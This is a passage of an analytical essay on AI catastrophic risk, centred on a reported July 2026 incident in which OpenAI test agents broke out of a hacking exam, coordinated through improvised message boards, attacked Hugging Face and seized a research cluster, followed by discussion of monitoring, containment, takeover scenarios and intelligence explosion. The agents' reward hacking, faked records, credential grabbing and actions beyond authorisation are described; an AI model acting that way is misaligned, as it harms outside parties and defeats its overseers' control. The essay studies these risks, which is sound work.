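| Long work that needs judgement | Partial | Models did poorly on METR's more open-ended tasks |
| Recognising tests | Present | Models regularly do so |
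| Hiding from oversight | Partial | They have done it in experiments, but often clumsily |
| Copying itself | Partial | Models have many of the component skills, but real conditions are harder |
| Surviving determined attempts at shutdown | Absent, as far as anyone has shown | No public test or incident has demonstrated it |
| Persuading people to help | Partial | Small favours are much easier than a lasting conspiracy |
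| Running physical systems without people | Absent | Power stations, chip factories and repairs still depend on people |

The February report stresses that a system would have to combine several of these over a long period in the real world. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right that no current model could take lasting control by itself, but the reason is narrower than a general lack of intelligence. Models seem to lack judgement when nobody marks their work, the ability to survive against opponents, and independence from people in the physical world.

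The judgement about surviving a shutdown is the least certain in the table, because a realistic test would require releasing a capable system against real defenders, which no responsible laboratory would do.

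## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI spent about three days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to test the agents' hacking ability on isolated computers. The accident was close to an experiment that no responsible laboratory would choose to run, with capable agents loose on the internet and real defenders against them.

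Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Statements about what the agents believed or wanted are shorthand for this written reasoning, which is the best evidence available but may not fully explain their actions.

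### What the agents did, and why

The exam, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden text. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, because it is hard to know in advance whether a weakness is usable. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

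On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack began on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers until the company shut them out on 13 July. The known damage was small. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the intruders got several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

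METR thinks most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exam's grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. Some had also read the published description of the exam and concluded that the grader would check how they had got the answer.

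METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the exam did not check how they got their answers, and the answers they already had would have passed.

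### How long it went unnoticed

The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the research model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes a shared internal system; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages |
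| 8 July | Agents sitting the exam set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI took 68 days from the first message to start the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity, and nine days from the start of the attack to learn that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

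Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of what its team had seen in late May. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, cleared the system and restarted the tests. New agents then rebuilt the message board within hours. Deleting the old messages had not removed the agents' tendency to leave them, which probably came from training. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

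After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster.

### How capable were they?

People arguing about the incident often mix up how capable the agents were, whether they had goals of their own, and whether better containment would have stopped them. A person can be alarmed about one of these without being alarmed about the others.

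The episode is very unlikely to have been a marketing stunt, as some people claimed, because METR had access to the transcripts. Platformer calls the claim ridiculous, since the agents hacked one of OpenAI's partners, the company failed to notice for days, and the police got involved. An expert quoted by Live Science makes the more reasonable point that AI companies gain from looking both powerful and responsible, so readers should separate the technical evidence from the story told about it.

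Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker he was struck that the agents combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system, though they had not invented a wholly new method of hacking. OpenAI says some of these weaknesses were previously unknown. The agents could not have looked those up, though the model's training data surely described similar ones. Their use of unknown weaknesses is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only repeat what people already know, though LeCun's exception for software covers it.

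Other successes needed less skill. OpenAI said the agents also reached credentials for four accounts on four services. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says that in several of those cases "the front door was left open".

The agents also did things together that METR thinks none of them would have managed alone. While one coordinator was active, it handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances in the exam but would give the others information. The agents impersonated each other by accident, overwrote each other's work and drew confident conclusions from very little data. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute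 deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

Soon afterwards, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Going rogue* that the incident was the clearest warning so far that AI was approaching dangerous levels of agency and raw intelligence. The incident is better evidence of the agents' persistence and teamwork than of their raw intelligence, since hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

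### Other evidence on cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

Security researchers had doubts because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let others check its account, and because the attackers relied mostly on existing hacking tools. Anthropic itself said that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult that work was. A model could do nearly all the work in an operation that would still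 fail without the few decisions people made. The campaign is reasonable evidence that models save skilled attackers labour, but weak evidence that models can replace those attackers.

It is clearer who did what in controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, these results would imply success rates of about 96 and 98 per cent per step.

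The improvement from April to May may be due to chance. With only ten attempts each time, a rise at least this large would happen almost one time in five even if the model had not improved. It matters more that a model could finish at all. But the Institute cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the test shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, not that it could keep control while people tried to remove it.

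Other models can't be counted on to show the restraint that OpenAI's agents showed during the July incident. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for permission. One of them vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. In August, the Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

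OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, the first model it had placed at that level. Under its April 2025 framework, a Critical model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and a company may choose the higher level out of caution. Even so, it means OpenAI believes it has since built a model considerably more capable than the research model behind the July attack, which it describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

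### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

Woodward rejected the idea that the system had run amok, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." LeCun told Fortune much the same in October. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

This is true of the general goal, which was to pass the exam, but not of the instructions. METR found that each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious aim.

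Many of the agents recognised this themselves. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Ben Goertzel told Egan in early August that the agents "didn't know they're cheating", but METR's findings three weeks later contradict him. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face gave a better description in Fortune (2026), saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

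LeCun's description fits the agents' training better than their instructions. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating that the checker fails to catch. In one training task, OpenAI found that an agent had copied the original version of the software it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Attempts to find hidden files and test code became more common over the same training run. So the agents were doing roughly what their training had rewarded, which was different from what anyone had asked for. People who worry about loss of control have long warned about this difference, so pointing it out does little to answer their concern.

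### Do they have goals of their own?

An essay in Social Europe makes the fullest case that such systems are not really agents. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. OpenAI's agents kept working on impossible tasks. The author argues that real agents would have questioned the tasks and probably refused them, or broken out to be free. People who follow absurd orders have to override goals of their own, which the author thinks these systems don't have.

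Some agents refused. One described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical" and declined to join. The essay argues that this suggests random variation rather than principle, because the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. That may be right, but hardly any behaviour could count as evidence of agency if obedience is taken to show that a system has no ends of its own and refusal is attributed to chance.

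OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This conflicts with the essay's further claim that the agents stayed wholly focused on the goals people had given them. The habit probably came from training that rewarded agents for working together, so it isn't evidence of an inner life, but it was still an aim that no person had chosen.

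*The content intelligence* (Holl, 2024) makes an earlier version of the argument. It argues that an AI working towards goals set by people is only an intelligent tool, that an AI without such goals would not inherently threaten humanity, and that people can switch today's systems off. The July agents did the damage while pursuing a goal that people had set. OpenAI could switch them off, but only after it noticed what they were doing.

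The Social Europe essay doesn't treat the lack of agency as reassuring either, and calls the systems extremely dangerous instruments. A guided missile has no goals of its own, but it is still dangerous to the people it is aimed at. The essay uses the point mainly to argue that the makers remain responsible. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly says in Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make the problem of control harder. Both are right that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, but that doesn't tell us how much damage a system can do.

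METR found some evidence against hidden goals. The agents tried hard to fool the automated grader, even faking parts of their own records, but they rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and then only weakly. None of them tried to warn a person about the attack, though, and at most six considered it. The evidence is also limited because METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

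Geoffrey Hinton told Egan that he expects AI systems to have more complex intentions as they get smarter. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, says in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that agents have so far stolen information as naively as children robbing a bank, and that it is only a matter of time before they can hide their tracks. The July incident does not show that either forecast is correct, but it does show that agents can do serious harm without wanting freedom or power.

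### Would better containment have been enough?

The sceptics' strongest argument is about the engineering. LeCun blames it, as does Gary Marcus, who told PBS that OpenAI's security was "amateur hour". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut the test computers off from the outside world altogether. Michael I. Jordan does not seem to have commented on the break-in, but *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, an earlier podcast interview, discusses safety as a property of the whole system. That view suits this failure, since the model, the sandbox, the monitoring and the staff's response all contributed.

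OpenAI largely agrees. It had monitors that read its agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

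Both findings are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the safeguards work by a little. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitoring it applied to past runs, and an attack is easier to catch after studying it. A hundredfold reduction would also have left about seven of the 700 attackers if each had decided independently. Seven agents might never have formed a group, but one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

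Outsiders have not tested these claims. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, a sceptical retrospective from late October, Higgins (2026) points out that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. He is right that this leaves an important gap. His claim that the agents were coordinating as instructed is less convincing, because METR found that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

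OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend) as of security. Alignment matters here because a sandbox has to withstand every agent inside it, and agents that are more determined to get out require a stronger sandbox.

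Even if LeCun is right that this incident was "totally preventable", preventing the next one depends on every developer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents within weeks of OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these may be trivial, so the total is a poor measure of how many were dangerous.

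OpenAI also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability soon. A company's sandbox doesn't protect against somebody who runs such a model at home and wants it to attack. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick argues that hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. She has a point if talk of rebellion distracts them from routine measures such as monitoring, but those measures protect only against systems that companies control.

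### How far is this from a catastrophe?

Hugging Face lost some credentials and private data, which is far less serious than mass death or a lasting loss of control. In September, Amodei warned of a persistent botnet taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be a far larger incident than this break-in.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts that such a possibility deserves serious investigation but asks for much stronger evidence. It cites physicists' fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and tested the bomb in 1945. The article also warns that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any measure to prevent it looks justified, however unlikely extinction is.

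The second point is fair, but it applies less to the botnet, because the damage Amodei had in mind is finite. If the attack would cost $300 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $3 billion, and removing the risk would be worth up to about that much. The comparison with 1942 is harder to apply, because the physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and nobody has a comparable theory of what a swarm of agents can do. The only evidence comes from experiments and accidents, which also makes it hard to show that the risk is close to zero.

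Self-spreading programs with no intelligence have already done enormous damage, so Amodei's scenario is not absurd. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, at more than $10 billion. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions is at least 20 times that, but a swarm might plausibly do that much damage if, unlike NotPetya, it could find new weaknesses as defenders closed the old ones.

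The July agents lacked some of what a persistent botnet would need. Their code reached other companies' servers, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers. When many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. To survive its developer's efforts to stop it, a swarm of agents would need to copy its model's weights to computers outside the developer's control, and OpenAI's summary mentions no stolen weights. Most hijacked home computers would be too weak to run a leading model, though they could carry out instructions from one running elsewhere.

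The agents also failed against defenders who knew they were there. Hugging Face expelled them within about three days of the start of the attack, and OpenAI began stopping them on the day of its alert. But they had gained control of a research cluster by then. A swarm running on its developer's computers doesn't need to steal anything or fight anyone until the developer notices it, and in July the agents attacked two companies before their developer noticed them.

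Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more worried. The introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises his view that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main things missing were treating people as obstacles and aiming to take over completely. He sees a risk that a swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

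This seems to understate what else was missing. An attack on a government would face armed people and computers with no internet connection, and would probably need human helpers. The July agents didn't have to deal with any of this. Christiano's lectures do discuss persuasion, robots and new weapons as things he expects AI systems to become good at, but the break-in provides no evidence about those abilities.

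At the other extreme, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to an alien invasion (Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). Unlike most of the sceptics, Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so his view does not depend on the models being unintelligent. But the comparison is poor, because people are building AI systems, and some of these systems have already broken into a company.

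Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. The Institute could get better evidence before then by repeating its 32-step attack with skilled defenders trying to remove the agents from the network, and measuring how long the agents stay on it.

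## The argument that a machine could improve itself

Meelis Kull expects the danger to come from AI systems that improve their own code, which is step 5 of the sceptics' argument. The idea is much older than language models, and people argued about it for decades with hardly any evidence. Much of the disagreement is now about the value of a single number, which nobody has measured well.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

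In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good began the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning.

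The argument needs four premises:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual task.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual task.
3. So the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.
4. The improvements don't shrink or slow down too much before the machines are far beyond us.

Good did not state the fourth premise, and his word "unquestionably" makes it easy to overlook that the argument needs it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 150. The next scores 175, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 200.

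The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. A machine that was excellent at AI research but bad at everything else could start the same process, so the explosion might begin well before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine. Good predicted too early a date when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was right to expect that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

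### A model of the feedback

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, tests the fourth premise with a simple model. The model assumes that AI systems can do all AI research and that computing power stays fixed, so progress has to come from better software.

If one such system writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to make its software twice as efficient, the first doubling takes two months. The same computers can then run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, so progress slows down. If they take three papers and four and a half instead, they last one and a half months and just over one month, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds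 up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, because twice as many copies are doing the research.

The general version uses S for the quality of the software, meaning how much research a fixed set of computers can do with it, and R for all the research done so far:

S = c × R^r

Here c is a constant, and r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Once AI does the research, the speed of research is proportional to S, so it doubles each time S doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

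| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 300 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 99 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 80 days |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. If r is above 1, the formula predicts infinitely good software within a finite time, which is 102 days if r is 2 and the first doubling takes 30 days. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. If r is below 1, there is no explosion, but progress could still be fast for a while. If r is 0.5, software improves by the same amount every month, and a first doubling in 30 days would still mean a thirteenfold improvement in the first year.

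Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling of S if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would, so S does not measure how clever a system is. Software that is 1,000 times better by this measure could mean 1,000 times as many researchers of the same ability. It is unclear how often more researchers could substitute for better ones.

### What is known about r

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought took most of its estimates from Epoch AI:

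| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Forethought's best guess for AI software | 1 to 4 |
| The same with computing power fixed | 0.5 to 2 |

Forethought's best guess is higher than most of the estimates because it allows for improvements that they leave out, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. Forethought thinks each of these could perhaps double r, but it has no direct measurement of either.

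The estimates are also weak. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in how good they were. Its image-recognition figure covers the computing needed to train a system, but the model requires the amount needed to run one. The follow-up paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that it and the original report both draw heavily on one set of estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024.

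The biggest problem is that researchers' computers improved at the same time. Suppose software doubled twice while research effort doubled once, which gives r = 2. If one of those software doublings came from faster computers, which allowed more experiments, the researchers contributed only the other and r is 1. This is why Forethought lowered its range for r to between 0.5 and 2. If the first doubling takes 30 days, a thousandfold improvement would take 99 days at r = 2 and 84 years at r = 0.5.

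So the historical data does not show whether to expect an explosion. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and favours experiments designed to settle the question. A commenter on the same post would rather study what stops AI from doing the research tasks, such as its poor ability to keep learning on the job. Both kinds of work seem worth doing, since r only matters to this argument once AI can do the research.

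### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

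Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, because r already accounts for them. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. This implies an r of roughly 5, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Thorstad's drug figures suggest a much lower r, and nobody knows whether AI software will be more like chips or drugs.

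Thorstad's better argument is that r would have to stay high through many doublings. In 1960, a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but growth later slowed, and the population may level off at around 11 billion. For the same reason, he rejects an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could not. That is one observation from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available.

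Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is a best possible program for any given computer. The disagreement is about whether r falls below 1 soon after AI matches human researchers or only much later. Children are some evidence for much later, because a child learns to talk from thousands of times fewer words than a language model does. Much better ways of learning must therefore be possible, though nobody knows how hard they would be to find. Sceptics cite this inefficiency as a reason not to fear today's models, but it also leaves a future AI researcher a lot of room to improve on them.

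Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. He makes a stronger point when he asks what "more intelligent" means. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

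In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's paper, and that people had devised every major advance in model design. He adds that research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weak evidence, because Good's argument doesn't predict one until machines can do the research.

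### Experiments take time and computing power

AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what happens. A million automated researchers with the same computers would soon be waiting for their turn. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, the whole can become at most ten times faster. If a project takes nine months of thinking and programming and one month of experiments, making the first part 1,000 times faster still leaves a little over a month. (Ten years of progress in one would be alarming enough, so this objection limits the speed of self-improvement more than it limits the danger.)

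Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. These savings are plausible, but Forethought recognises that past researchers may have found many of their improvements by being the first to work at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale to explore.

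Training a leading model can also take months, which would limit how quickly each generation could follow the last. Developers could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could be cut to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, though this depends on efficiency continuing to improve.

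Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in an intelligence explosion, also expects these limits to greatly reduce the gains. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he guessed that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that making their computers 1,000 times faster would help by a factor of five at most. These guesses suggest that the disagreement about bottlenecks is partly one of degree.

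### Chollet's essay, and capability without power

Yudkowsky was replying to François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published two years before the ARC puzzles. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for some situation, and cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. The theorem is true but has little bearing on the question, because most of those possible problems have no pattern. In the real world, just counting past heads and tails is enough to learn the bias of any coin. People have also worked on the Moon, though they did not evolve to do so.

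Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved little. In his view, it takes a whole civilisation to design an AI, so no single AI could design a better one. MIRI replies that all human brains are much alike, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do, just as the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee tell us little about whether humans can build a rocket.

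Both points have some force. Human brains were necessary for building rockets but not sufficient, since people with much the same brains went thousands of years without them. An AI doing research would not have to repeat those years, because it would start with most of what civilisation has written down. It would still depend on other people's factories and electricity, and this is the part of Chollet's argument that has held up best.

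He also claimed that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice because obstacles build up as fast as the improvements, which corresponds to r = 0.5 in the model. Yudkowsky answered with a graph of world economic output, which has grown exponentially despite many obstacles. That refutes the general claim, but an economy that grows by a few per cent a year is no precedent for software that doubles every month.

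Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which depends on access, money and other people's cooperation as well as capability. A system could become extremely good at research inside a data centre while its owners kept it away from bank accounts and power stations, so even an intelligence explosion might not cause a catastrophe.

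The distinction is useful, but relying on the gap to stay wide would be unwise. Companies have commercial reasons to give capable systems more access, and the July agents gained access that nobody had given them. A system that improved within weeks would also leave people little time to decide which permissions to withdraw.

### Where would the new knowledge come from?

People built up their knowledge by trying things, keeping what worked and passing it on. As Yudkowsky puts it, civilisation taught itself, because "we didn't learn from aliens". This is a reply to two objections. If a model's ability comes from human text, as step 1 says, it is hard to see how the model could go far beyond the people who wrote it. The supply of text is also limited.

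DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did something similar with the board game Go in 2017. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and, within three days of playing against itself, was far better than any person.

At each turn, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program then looked ahead from those moves and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After the game, training adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. The new knowledge came from the search and from the results of the games.

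Self-play works in Go for reasons that don't always apply elsewhere. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the rules determine who has won. A game takes little time, so the system can play millions. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so it can nearly always learn something from the result.

If a model writes essays and a copy of it marks them, training will favour whatever the copy marks highly, including its mistakes, and nothing in the process will correct them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) notes that the newest gains were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the answers are clear. It also cites David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, who think progress towards general intelligence will depend on data that agents generate by interacting with their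 environment.

In AI research, a program can check many ideas, for example by measuring whether a change to the training method lowers a model's prediction error. But a check can take days and thousands of chips, while a game of Go takes very little time or computing power. Whether a new line of research is worth years of effort is even harder to check. Self-play therefore shows that a system can improve without human examples, but not that it could improve at AI research nearly as fast as at Go.

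In Geoffrey Hinton's version of the argument, copies of an artificial brain pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Michael I. Jordan rejected every step of this argument when he spoke to Cerf. He has a good case against the first step, that we know how the brain works, since scientists still have a lot to find out about how it learns. But the rest of the argument doesn't need that step, because developers built language models without that knowledge. Companies routinely use copying and pooling to train large models. Many identical copies each process different text, and a program averages the resulting changes to the weights and applies them to every copy. Every copy therefore learns from all the text, whereas a thousand people can't each read a different book and then all remember the whole thousand.

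The last step is the doubtful one. A thousand copies can read about a thousand times as fast as one, but this is a single large gain, and each doubling of the text reduces the error by less than the previous doubling did. Growth becomes exponential only if what the copies learn helps them produce more copies or better ones. This is Good's argument again, and it depends on r.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But it also warned that the first systems to match human researchers might work thousands of times more slowly than an expert, in which case ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts.

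### "Not now" and "possibly later"

The claim that AI systems are not a catastrophic threat now is consistent with the claim that they might be one later, because the first is about what current systems can do and the second is about how fast that could change. Similarly, a town with ten cases of an infection does not have an epidemic, but if the number doubles every three days, it will have about 10,000 cases in a month.

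Kull's position has the same form. His "close to zero" refers to today's capabilities, and he also says in ERR News' *Estonian scientists say AI development should be slowed down* that people shouldn't build vastly more intelligent systems until they have better ways to control them. Brookings took a similar view of the danger in July 2025 but concluded that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim was about the agents of mid-2025 and needs checking again for each new generation.

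Steps 1 and 5 are harder to combine than steps 4 and 5. Someone who thinks that models only replay human text has to explain how a future system could improve itself, either by learning from its own experiments or by using a design quite unlike today's. Kull avoids this problem because he bases his case for calm on what the systems can do now rather than on a theory of where their abilities come from.

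Different findings would bear on the two claims:

| Finding | "Not now" | "Possibly later" |
|---|---|---|
| Current models make novices several times as likely to complete the virus tasks | Weaker | Little change |
| Agents hold a network for weeks against skilled defenders | Weaker | Little change |
| Current models fail in both tests | Stronger | Little change |
| With computing power fixed, each software doubling takes less than twice the research of the last | Little change | Stronger |
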